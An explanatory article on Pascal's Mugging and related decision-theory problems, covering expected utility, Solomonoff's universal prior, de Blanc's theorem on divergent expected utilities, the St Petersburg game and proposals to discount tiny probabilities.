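# Tiny probabilities, extreme outcomes and manipulated priors in decision theory

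## What is Pascal's Mugging, and what does it assume?

Pascal's Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. A stranger asks for a small payment and promises, or threatens, something enormous. The victim is nearly sure that the stranger is lying. But the stranger can name an outcome so big that a victim who weighs outcomes by their probability will conclude that paying is the better bet. Many people find this absurd, yet it follows by simple arithmetic from a standard account of rational choice. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story as a three-page dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), and philosophers have mostly worked from that version since.

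### Expected utility, priors and evidence

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson use the example of a coin bet that pays 10 dollars on heads and costs 1 dollar on tails. For someone who values every dollar equally, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Refusing has an expected utility of 0, so an agent who maximises expected utility takes the bet.

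An agent's utility is unbounded if it has no upper limit, so that for any outcome, some other outcome is a thousand times better. Someone who values each additional happy day as much as the last, so that 2,000 are exactly twice as good as 1,000, has unbounded utility. Each outcome can still have finite utility, just as every whole number is finite even though there is no largest one.

A prior is the probability that an agent assigns to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence in question. If all you know about an urn is that its balls are either all black or all white, one half for each is a natural prior. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, and is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If a smoke alarm sounds in 90% of fires and on 1% of nights without a fire, the likelihood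 ratio is 90 in favour of fire. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so someone who put the odds of a fire tonight at 1 to 1,000 should, on hearing the alarm, put them at 90 to 1,000, a probability of about 8%.

Choosing a prior is easy for an urn, but much harder for the hypothesis that a stranger in an alley has magical powers. Yudkowsky's version of the problem relies on one general answer, the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. As Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, this approach treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates what the hypothesis predicts. The description length of a hypothesis, $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest such program, and the hypothesis gets a prior of $2^{-K}$.

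Each extra bit therefore halves the prior. If you typed a program by flipping a coin for each bit, the chance of producing one particular program of $n$ bits would be 1 in $2^n$. Rathmanner and Hutter present the result as combining two old principles. Epicurus held that one should keep every theory that fits the observations, so every computable hypothesis gets some weight above zero. William of Ockham preferred the simpler theory, so shorter programs get more weight.

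Twenty extra bits lower a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor of 1,048,576. In a later post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that this penalty is milder than it sounds. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to 1 brings such a hypothesis back to about even odds, and evidence that strong is easy to get. For example, someone who flips a coin twenty times and writes down the results correctly believes in a sequence that had a prior probability of less than one in a million.

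An explanation's length in English is a poor guide to its length in bits when written as a program. "Thor did it" is a short explanation of lightning, but a program that simulates Thor has to simulate a whole mind, so it is far longer than one that computes the equations of electromagnetism. The most important feature of the universal prior for the mugging is that it depends on the program's length and not on how long the program runs, how much memory it needs or how many people live in the world it computes.

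### Five dollars against 3^^^^3 lives

In Yudkowsky's story a stranger says: give me five dollars, or I will use my magic powers from outside the Matrix to run a computer that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. (The Matrix is the simulated world of the film.)

The number 3^^^^3 is written in a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for very large quantities. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, all of them 3s, that is 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall. Writing it out in ordinary digits would take vastly more material than the known universe contains. A fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation, which makes 3^^^^3 far larger still. Yet a very short program can compute it, given enough time and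 memory, because the program has to contain only the number 3 and the rule for the arrows.

Yudkowsky grants that the stranger's claim is much more complicated than it sounds. For it to be true, our world has to be a simulation, the computer outside has to be able to run enormous further simulations, and the stranger has to be in contact with whoever operates it. Specifying all of this takes bits, which lowers the prior, but not nearly enough. Suppose the probability is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplied by 3^^^^3, it still gives 3^^^^3 for all practical purposes, which far outweighs the loss of five dollars.

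*Pascal's Muggle* uses two smaller numbers to show where the problem begins. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googol lives, or $10^{100}$. Since $2^{-332}$ is roughly $10^{-100}$, a claim that takes more than about 332 bits to specify has a prior low enough to cancel the offer. A full account of the stranger's universe, his mind and his motives could plausibly take more than that. But suppose he offers a googolplex lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol. To cancel that offer, his claim would have to take more than a googol bits to specify, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. The claim clearly doesn't take that many bits, because the only new part is the phrase "10 to the power of a googol", which adds just a few bits to the description.

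Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried that a program built to maximise expected utility under the universal prior would act on the calculation, whereas a person would dismiss the stranger even without being able to say why.

### Bostrom's dialogue

Bostrom lets the victim pick his own probabilities instead of using the universal prior. In his dialogue, the mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for double its value tomorrow. Pascal declines, even when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the value. He puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal reasonably replies that while he may have a 1-in-1,000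 chance of getting 100 livres tomorrow, his chance of getting 20,000 is much lower, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

So far Pascal's credence (his degree of belief) has fallen as the promise has grown, and he has kept his wallet. The mugger then claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can supply any finite amount of utility. Pascal gives this one chance in a quadrillion. The mugger asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will also use them to deliver on *any* promise he might make tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion.

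The rest is multiplication. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, which the two men agree to call 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

$$\frac{1}{10^{16}} \times 10^{18} = 100$$

Pascal expects to gain about 100 Utils by giving up 1. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

The order of events matters a lot in the mugging, because Pascal commits himself to odds before the mugger says what he is offering. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a warier Pascal, who refuses to quote any odds until he has heard the reward. He compares the trick to a game of naming the higher number, in which whoever goes second always wins.

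Yudkowsky objects that the number in Bostrom's version is too small. He would put the chance that a random stranger controls the simulation below 1 in $10^{18}$, which makes an offer of $10^{18}$ happy days not worth taking. Under the universal prior, only a number with an exponent on top of an exponent, such as a googolplex, is sure to outweigh the penalty for complexity. He is right, but this is not really an objection to Bostrom, whose Pascal has already stated a credence and so can be mugged without any theory of priors. Bostrom's version works against anyone who names a fixed probability for "any promise whatever", while Yudkowsky's works against an agent who instead waits to hear the exact claim before calculating, because the prior itself falls too slowly as the promised reward grows.

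### How the Mugging differs from Pascal's Wager

The historical Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that one should wager on God's existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out a version in which wagering for God brings infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite utility. This version also assumes that rationality requires assigning a positive probability to God's existence and maximising expected utility. Any positive probability times infinity is infinity, so one should wager for God whether the probability is a half or one in a trillion.

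The argument depends on infinite utility, which critics have attacked. Hájek and Jackson describe the problem of mixed strategies. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as wagering outright. So does wagering only if you win a lottery with a million tickets. The argument therefore fails to single out wagering for God as what you should do. Infinite utility also violates an axiom in classical formulations of decision theory, by which a small change in probability should change a gamble's value only slightly. A gamble on salvation is better than a dollar at every probability above zero, but worse at zero. One can therefore reply to Pascal that the theory was never meant to cover such cases.

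Neither reply works against the mugger. When Bostrom's Pascal says he has begun to have doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". Half the chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days is worth half as much, as it should be, and the offer breaks no axiom.

The best-known objection to the Wager, that there are many possible gods with opposite demands, is harder to apply to the Mugging. Yudkowsky suggests that it is easy to argue that infinite rewards cancel out, since featureless infinities are all the same size. Finite amounts cancel only if the probabilities balance exactly. If the chance that paying saves 3^^^^3 people differs even minutely from the chance that paying kills them, that difference times 3^^^^3 determines the decision. Hiller and Hasan defend a cancellation of this kind, with a rival mugger who rewards refusal, but they have to argue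 that the two possibilities are symmetric.

Pascal's Wager and Pascal's Mugging are not completely distinct, because the Wager does not need an infinite reward either. Hájek and Jackson observe that the Wager's audience is finite, so some member of it assigns the lowest positive probability to God's existence. A finite reward large enough to persuade that person would also persuade everyone else. The mugger likewise offers a finite reward large enough to persuade one person.

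### What produces the result

The victim has to pay only if several things hold together, and nearly every proposed solution denies one of them.

One assumption is that utility has no upper limit. Suppose Pascal's utility were capped at the value of $10^{15}$ happy days. If his credence that the mugger would deliver were 1 in $10^{16}$, no promise could be worth more than a tenth of a day to him, and raising the offer further would not help the mugger. Bostrom's Pascal also says he rejects risk aversion and does not value later days less than earlier ones. The mugger replies that this makes things easier but isn't strictly necessary.

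The credence must also fail to fall as fast as the promise grows. Hiller and Hasan show what happens otherwise. Their Pascal puts the probability of receiving $x$ days of bliss at

$$\frac{1}{10^6 \times (x + 1{,}000)}$$

and on this formula a promise of any size is worth less than a millionth of a day. The mugger answers that whenever he promises $x$ days, $2^x$ colleagues will silently promise the same, and the sum of Pascal's expected gains then grows without limit. Pascal switches to a formula that falls exponentially, which would save his wallet. The mugger calls this ad hoc, and Pascal admits that, apart from wanting to keep the sum finite, he has no clear idea what the formula should look like. The universal prior is at least not made to order in this way, but it does not fall fast enough. Yudkowsky considered adding a penalty for hypotheses that need a great deal of time or memory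 to compute. That would stop the mugger. It would also favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, which is much cheaper to compute than real galaxies. A related proposal, the leverage penalty, cuts the prior in proportion to how many people the hypothesis says one can affect.

Finally, the victim maximises expected utility and counts every possible outcome, however unlikely. An agent who treated a probability of one in 10 quadrillion as zero would refuse to pay. So would an agent who thought the reward equally likely whether or not he paid, because paying would not increase his expected reward.

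### Three problems under one name

The mugger makes for a good story, but he also mixes up difficulties that have different causes and may need different solutions.

Very unlikely outcomes can dominate a decision even when nobody is promoting them. Hájek and Jackson ask the reader to pick a random person in a stadium crowd, who has said nothing. There is some minute probability that this person has the mugger's powers and would repay a wallet with an astronomical reward. By the same calculation as before, one should give them the wallet, and the same reasoning applies to everyone else in the crowd. There is also some probability that they would punish the gift, so it is hard to say how the whole calculation comes out. Yudkowsky later regretted not making clear that his problem was general in this way. With the universal prior and unbounded utility, remote scenarios dominate every decision,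 and the sums that define expected utility may not converge.

A mugger who chooses the number is an adversary who studies how his victim decides and shapes his claim to fit. Bostrom's mugger accepts Pascal's credence and names a payoff a hundred times what would make the deal fair. He could do the same again tomorrow. A rule that handles natural long shots well may do badly against a mugger, who can look for claims that the rule would accept. Yudkowsky wondered whether his own reluctance to pay was an instinct to resist arguments that "anyone could make".

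The remaining problem is that other agents can influence the victim's prior, the probabilities he starts from. They can do this without making him an offer or even communicating with him, and the payoffs may be ordinary. Mathematics alone is supposed to fix the universal prior, but it gives weight to some programs that compute entire worlds, and those worlds can have inhabitants. If the inhabitants can control what their program outputs, they may be able to sway the predictions of an agent who uses the prior. Capping the victim's utility would not solve this problem, because it concerns his beliefs rather than his values.

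### High stakes are not enough

People also use the name for cases that involve none of these problems. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky complains that "Pascal's Mugging" has come to mean the feeling of being mugged that some people get from any charitable appeal with very high stakes, whether or not the probability is low. This made him regret inventing the term. *Pascal's mugging*, a topic page on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), also specifies that the term requires both very high stakes and a very small probability.

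How small the probability must be is a matter of judgement, but ordinary risks are far too probable to qualify. Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, notes that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or take steps to prevent them, and argues that risks at least that probable should not raise the worry. He gives a $10^{-20}$ chance of a benefit of $10^{40}$ as a case that should raise it. This has the same expected value as a certain benefit of $10^{20}$, but few people would treat the two as equally good. The relevant probability is the chance that one's own action makes the difference. Even when a flood is nearly certain, adding a single sandbag may have almost no chance of holding it back.

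## Why can a very small probability dominate a decision?

An agent can face extreme payoffs even when no mugger has promised or threatened anything. Suppose the agent has a list of hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 has a probability of 1/2, hypothesis 2 has 1/4, and hypothesis $n$ has $2^{-n}$, so the probabilities add up to 1. If some action is worth $3^n$ units of utility when hypothesis $n$ is true, the utility triples each time the probability halves.

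Hypothesis $n$ contributes $2^{-n} \times 3^n = 1.5^n$ to the action's expected utility, which is about 58 at $n = 10$ and 3,325 at $n = 20$. The first $N$ terms add up to $3 \times (1.5^N - 1)$, which grows without limit as $N$ increases. The first ten hypotheses cover 99.9% of the probability and contribute about 170 in total, while the next ten cover less than 0.1% and contribute about 9,800.

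Such a sum diverges. If every term is a gain, we can call the expected utility infinite, but if some terms are huge losses, the running total may swing back and forth forever, and then the action has no expected utility.

Unbounded utility alone does not make expected utility diverge. If the action were worth $n$ under hypothesis $n$, its utility would have no upper limit, but its expected utility would be 2. With payoffs of $1.5^n$, it would still be only 3. The result depends on whether the utilities grow faster than the probabilities shrink. The toy example assumes that they do, but this follows from the universal prior without a separate assumption.

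### How a short description names a huge number

An extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight under the universal prior, but it can far more than double the number the hypothesis describes. In the arrow notation from Yudkowsky's story, 10↑↑2 is ten billion, and 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) estimates that printing those zeros would take a stack of paper a thousand feet high. 10↑↑4 has far more digits than the universe has atoms. Changing the 3 to a 4 adds only one binary digit to the description, and adding another arrow takes only a few more.

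A short work-in-progress note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, turns this into an explicit sum. It assumes that utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, even if the lives are identical. Now consider a program that does the following:

1. It reproduces everything you have observed so far, from a stored copy.
2. It computes the number $f(m) = m$↑↑↑$m$.
3. It simulates one long happy human life, $f(m)$ times over.

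The stored copy makes the program very long, but its length is a constant $C$ that does not depend on $m$. Writing down $m$ takes about $\log_2 m$ more bits, so the prior is roughly $2^{-C}/m$, and the expected utility includes the sum of $2^{-C} f(m)/m$ over every $m$. The program runs four lives for $m = 2$ and 3↑↑↑3 lives for $m = 3$, a number so large that the constant $2^{-C}$ no longer matters.

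(The weights $1/m$ cannot be quite right, since they add up to infinity. A program also has to mark where $m$ ends, which takes some extra bits. But even the wasteful method of writing each digit of $m$ twice only lowers the weights to about $1/m^2$, and $f(m)/m^2$ explodes just the same.)

Nobody believes this silly hypothesis, but no past observation counts against it, because the program has all of them built in. Only the program's length reflects how silly the hypothesis is, and the agent has already lowered its probability for that.

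### De Blanc's theorem

Yudkowsky writes in *Pascal's Mugging* that he discussed a variant of the problem with Peter de Blanc in the summer of 2006. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that the problem extends well beyond one strange program and one particular prior.

In his model, the agent feeds a whole number into an unknown environment and gets a whole number back. One can think of the input as an action and the output as what the agent then observes. The environment is some function from inputs to outputs. The agent has tried finitely many inputs, and is considering a new one, $k$. The theorem has these conditions:

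- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the data so far, and each of these has a positive probability.
- The prior has a computable floor. There is a computable function that takes a program's number in a standard list of all programs and returns a positive amount, and the corresponding hypothesis is at least that probable. The prior itself need not be computable.
- The utility of an output, ignoring its sign, is at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

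Under these conditions, the expected utility of $k$, which is the sum of $p(f) \times U(f(k))$ over all hypotheses $f$, does not converge for any input $k$ that the agent has not yet tried. The expected utilities of a computable utility function therefore converge if and only if the function is bounded.

The universal prior meets the condition about the floor, although nobody can compute it in general. The shorter a hypothesis's shortest program, the higher its prior, and that program may be impossible to find. But any known program for the hypothesis sets a floor for its prior, because the shortest program cannot be longer than the known one.

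### How the proof works

The proof relies on a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that follows a fixed list of rules, and the $n$th Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps taken by any $n$-rule machine that eventually stops. The first five are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Nobody knows the sixth. In June 2025 a contributor known only as mxdys found a six-rule machine that stops after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, and the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page lists it as the record holder. The number 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of 2s whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 2s.

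No computable function gives an upper bound on all of these numbers. If one did, you could test whether any given machine halts by running it for the number of steps the function gives. A machine still running after that would never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such general test exists.

De Blanc defines $B(x)$ as the largest output that any of the first $x$ programs gives on input $k$. He first shows that $B$ overtakes every computable function $f$ infinitely often. If it overtook $f$ only finitely many times, adding a large enough constant to $f$ would give a computable function $F$ that is always above $B$. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can use its own number in the list, so there is a program, number $p$, that outputs $F(p)$. But $B(p)$ is at least as large as program $p$'s output, so $F$ is not above $B$ at $p$, which is a contradiction.

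Next, he turns each program into a hypothesis about the environment. Suppose program $n$ outputs a number on input $k$. The matching hypothesis returns the known data on every input the agent has tried. On any other input, it runs program $n$ and then searches for the first output whose guaranteed utility is at least program $n$'s number. The search always ends because the guaranteed utility is computable and has no limit. The hypothesis is therefore a computable function that fits the data, so the agent must give it a positive probability.

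The utilities of these hypotheses grow at least as fast as $B$. Their probabilities cannot fall below the computable floor, so one divided by the probability grows no faster than a computable function. Since $B$ overtakes every computable function infinitely often, infinitely many hypotheses have a probability times utility with an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum of these terms cannot converge.

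The argument also holds for penalties other than halving a hypothesis's prior for every extra bit. If an agent divided the prior by a googolplex for each extra bit, the theorem would still apply, because that penalty is also computable.

### A failed counterexample

In 2011 a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, tried to refute the theorem with a case in which the sum converges. The post uses hypotheses with probabilities $3/4^i$, which add up to 1, and chooses them so that the utility under hypothesis $i$ is at most $2^i$. Utility has no upper limit, yet the expected utility is at most $3 \times (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots) = 3$.

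The arithmetic is right, but nobody can choose the hypotheses under the theorem's assumptions, because the agent has to include every computable function that fits the data. The author objected that one may choose any single case as a counterexample. A commenter responded by altering the fourth function on the author's list, keeping its values on the inputs already tried and changing them everywhere else. The data could not distinguish the altered function from the original, so the agent would have to include both, but the altered one was not on the list. The author then conceded the mistake.

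As another commenter noted, the sums would converge if the agent could assign zero probability to hypotheses whose only support is that nobody has ruled them out. His example was the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on October 21, 2011.

Another comment in the thread made the fair point that the theorem is easy to overstate, because it depends on an odd requirement: one must be able to compute a floor for each program's probability without knowing whether the program will ever produce an answer. If an agent instead took the weights $2^{-n}$ and divided each by one plus the size of the utility that hypothesis $n$ yields, every hypothesis would keep a positive probability and the expected utility would be finite. But such a prior has no computable floor, since one would have to run the programs to find out how much utility they yield, and some never finish. It also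 makes a hypothesis less probable purely because more is at stake, which needs some justification. The theorem therefore covers a very large class of priors, those that judge a hypothesis by its description, as Solomonoff's does, but it does not show that every open-minded prior leads to divergence.

### From single actions to whole policies

In the 2007 model, the agent chooses one input. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning machine. Utility now depends on the agent's entire infinite sequence of perceptions. The agent again gives every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower bound. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. If utility has no upper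 limit, in a suitably computable sense, then the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or $+\infty$. If utility also has no lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

Updating on evidence never makes the troublesome environments less probable than they were at the start, because they perfectly match everything the agent has seen.

The problem in both theorems remains when the agent compares two actions. The environments that de Blanc constructs deliver their enormous utility whatever the agent does next, so they cancel in the comparison. But the same construction also yields hypotheses that give enormous utility after one action and a fixed small amount after the other. The difference in expected utility between the two actions therefore also has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, and, like the original sums, it does not converge.

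De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the divergence. First, the agent could care about something other than its own perceptions. He calls the assumption that it cares only about perceptions perhaps the most philosophically questionable one in the paper. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends instead of the family and friends themselves. Dropping this assumption seems to help only in limited cases, though, because the program that runs happy lives also makes the sum diverge, even though its utility comes from the lives themselves. Second, utility could be uncomputable. His example is an agent that values a sequence of perceptions by the length of its shortest description, which has no upper limit but grows slowly enough for the expected utility to be finite. It is hard to imagine anyone having those values. Third, the agent could consider fewer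 hypotheses, as in the failed counterexample. Fourth, utility could be bounded, which guarantees convergence. De Blanc thinks this may be the simplest approach.

### The St Petersburg game

Divergent expectations are much older than computers. In the St Petersburg game, you flip a fair coin until it first lands heads, and if this takes $n$ flips you win $2^n$ dollars. You have a 1/2 chance of 2 dollars, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds exactly 1 dollar to the expected value:

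$$\frac{1}{2} \times 2 + \frac{1}{4} \times 4 + \frac{1}{8} \times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

So if you maximise expected money, you should pay any price to play, even though you will win no more than 4 dollars three times out of four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the problem to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. The name comes from the St Petersburg academy's journal, where his cousin Daniel published an analysis in 1738.

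The early solutions held that the value of money to a player does not rise in proportion to the amount. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer observed that 20 million coins would give him no more pleasure than 10 million. He also tried valuing a sum of money at its square root. With prizes of 1, 2, 4 and so on, that makes the game worth about as much as 2.9 coins for certain. Daniel Bernoulli used logarithms to similar effect. These answers work for the original prizes, but Karl Menger showed in 1934 that the paradox returns if the prizes grow fast enough to offset the declining value of each extra coin. The modern version offers a prize of any kind worth $2^n$ units of *utility*, which is possible if utility has no upper limit.

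Alan Hájek and Harris Nover argue that the game is worth more than any finite amount. A version that the host calls off after ten flips has an expected utility of 10, and one that ends after twenty has 20. The full game is at least as good as every such version, so no finite price is too high. But every possible prize is finite, so a player who paid what the game is worth would be certain to lose. As Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs put it, whatever the game is worth, none of its outcomes could be worth exactly that much.

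This game poses a problem for a maximiser of expected utility even if it is almost certain that nobody can run it. Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers it is a liar, because no bank is large enough. But Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that the paradox is contagious. If you give the offer even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being genuine, accepting it has infinite expected utility, for the same reason as in Pascal's Wager. The same is true of anything else you do that has some chance of leading to such a game.

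### Can one rank gambles whose sums diverge?

Part of the contagion comes from treating all infinite expectations as equal. A 50% chance of playing the St Petersburg game ought to be worth half as much as playing it for certain, but both have an expected value of $\infty$. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, gives these expectations more precise values using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones and obey most of the same arithmetic.

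Ord defines the value of an infinite sum by its running totals. The running totals of $1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$ are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and he calls the resulting infinite number $\omega$. The running totals of $2 + 2 + 2 + \dots$ are twice as large, so that sum is $2\omega$. By this method, the toy series at the start of the section, added up one hypothesis at a time, is worth $3 \times (1.5^\omega - 1)$. Halving the chance of that gamble halves its value, and adding a dollar to it makes it worth slightly more. Ord concludes that it is premature to limit utility just to avoid infinite sums, because a limit also changes how one ranks ordinary finite options.

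This is a good reply to the complaint that infinite expectations leave an agent with nothing to compare, but it has several drawbacks, most of which Ord sets out himself. The value depends on the order in which you add up the terms. The St Petersburg game is worth $\omega$ if you add flip by flip, but only about $\log_2 \omega$, a far smaller infinity, if you add by level of utility. The game is also still worth more than anything you could win from it.

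Sums that alternate between gains and losses are harder still. The running totals of $1 - 2 + 3 - 4 + \dots$ are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. Whether the result is a positive or a negative infinity depends on a technical choice in constructing the hyperreals, and nobody can fully specify such a choice. Ord prefers to say that it is indeterminate whether this sum is above zero. An agent that takes seriously every computable way an action could turn out extremely well or extremely badly should expect to face many such sums, so the method may often give it no verdict.

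Where the method does give a verdict, people can find that verdict absurd. Ord acknowledges that his theory is fanatical, meaning that it ranks any ordinary chance of an infinitely valuable outcome, however small, above every finite good. He doubts that a better treatment of infinity would fix this, since Bostrom's mugger causes similar trouble with finite amounts. His best guess is that the answer lies in limits on how much morality can demand of us. We might be permitted to refuse the long shot even if taking it would be better.

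### Stopping the sum early

No real agent considers infinitely many hypotheses, so in practice an agent adds up only the outcomes that seem worth considering. Leaving out the later terms introduces only a small error in most sums, because those terms are small, but the error can be large in a divergent sum, where the later terms are the large ones.

A chart can show everything that might follow from an action, with less probable outcomes further to the right and better outcomes higher up. For a donation of malaria nets, the likely results are on the left, such as a child who survives. Further right, the child grows up to cure cancer, or the shipment starts a war. Further still, the nets save a visitor from another dimension who then rescues $10^{10^{10^{10}}}$ people, or kills that many. If the best and worst outcomes grow more extreme faster than their probabilities fall, the chart looks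 like a funnel that opens to the right. Ignoring outcomes below some probability gives a finite expected value, but the outcomes just above that cutoff determine most of it.

The table gives the total for the toy series when the agent stops at a given hypothesis, first with all payoffs as gains and then with losses at the odd-numbered hypotheses.

| Last hypothesis counted | Its probability | Total, all gains | Total, odd ones losses |
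|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 170 | 34 |
| 11 | 1 in 2,048 | 256 | −52 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 9,973 | 1,995 |
| 21 | 1 in 2,097,152 | 14,961 | −2,993 |

Suppose the alternative is a sure gain of 1,000. When every payoff is a gain, an agent that stops at hypothesis 10 takes the sure gain, while one that stops at hypothesis 20 takes the gamble. In the last column, adding one hypothesis turns a very good action into a terrible one, and adding the next would make it very good again. The least probable hypothesis the agent considers always contributes about a third of the all-gains total.

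Many bizarre possibilities are probably roughly neutral, but neutral outcomes add nothing to the expected utility, so no number of them can offset an occasional outcome that outweighs everything before it. Because the total never settles on a final value, considering more possibilities does not bring the agent closer to a right answer, as it would if the sum converged.

A problem that arises at an infinite limit may also arise at a point one can actually reach, according to a rule of thumb in the comments on the LessWrong post. It was a reply to a commenter who called the whole subject "fantasy mathematics" because we can forget about most things after the heat death of the universe. In the toy series, the gamble overtakes a sure gain of 1,000 at hypothesis 15, whose probability is about 1 in 33,000.

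## Can an agent ignore very small probabilities?

The most direct way to stop remote possibilities from dominating a decision is to ignore them. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 for his own St Petersburg game, writing that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". The agent chooses a cut-off, treats every probability below it as zero, and maximises expected utility as usual. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, or small-probability discounting.

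The rule gives the St Petersburg game a sensible price. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 possible lengths of the game count. Each adds 1 dollar to the expected value, so the game is worth about 13 dollars.

Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) describes how later writers chose the threshold below which to ignore a probability. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon picked 1 in 10,000 because he took it to be the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet picked 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because he thought nobody would worry about it.

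Two philosophers have recently revived the proposal. In *Is evaluative compositionality a requirement of rationality?* (2014), Nicholas Smith wanted a definite value for the Pasadena game, a variant of the St Petersburg game. Its possible payoffs alternate between wins and losses, and the terms of its expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. In that order they add up to about 0.69, but reordering them can give any total. Ignoring outcomes below some probability leaves finitely many terms, so their order no longer affects the total. Smith also argues that practical norms always allow some tolerance, so rationality can't require an agent to consider every probability, however small. He concludes that agents may ignore very small probabilities but don't have to.

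Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, goes further and says that agents should ignore very small probabilities. He objects that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly ruin themselves by paying for long shots. His cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row, though he lets other people choose differently within reason. Bostrom's Pascal put the chance that the mugger would deliver on his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so with Monton's cut-off Pascal would have kept his wallet.

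Any exact cut-off makes an agent's choices change abruptly. If utility is unbounded, an agent with Monton's cut-off would still give up any finite sure good for a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance of a large enough prize, but would refuse the same prize at slightly longer odds. Kosonen objects that a gamble just above the cut-off seems no more reasonable than one just below it. An agent who ignores probabilities below a cut-off would also pay a substantial sum for a tiny increase in a prize's probability if that increase brought it above the cut-off. In *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024), she treats this as a violation of Continuity, the same axiom that the infinite reward in Pascal's Wager violates. A vague cut-off might reduce the problem.

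It is harder to specify what the small probabilities are probabilities of. Monton admits that he does not yet have a "perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory", and the obvious ways of making the rule precise lead to strange choices.

### Dropping improbable outcomes

In the simplest version, the agent considers each option and deletes every outcome with a probability below the cut-off. She then scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, and calculates the option's expected utility.

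*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) gives a counterexample to this version. A machine picks a whole number at random between −1 and some large number $N$, and you receive that many dollars. If $N$ is a million, you win almost 500,000 dollars on average and can lose at most 1 dollar, so you should obviously play. But each number has a chance of just under 1 in a million, so an agent with Buffon's cut-off ignores every outcome and has nothing left to evaluate.

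Lowering the cut-off helps only until someone picks a larger $N$. Kosonen adds a case in which an ideally sharp dart is thrown at a board where every point gives a different utility. The chance of hitting any particular point is zero, so an agent with any cut-off above zero would ignore every outcome.

Whether an agent ignores a risk also depends on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. Suppose a city has a 1-in-100 chance of being destroyed this century, and that the risk is constant over time. The chance of destruction in any given year is about 1 in 9,950, just above Buffon's cut-off. In any given minute it is about 1 in 5.2 billion. A planner who applies Buffon's cut-off to the century as a whole will take the risk into account, but one who applies it to each of the 52 million minutes separately will ignore the risk in every one. The same problem arises with Monton's lower cut-off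 if the planner uses intervals shorter than about a sixth of a millisecond.

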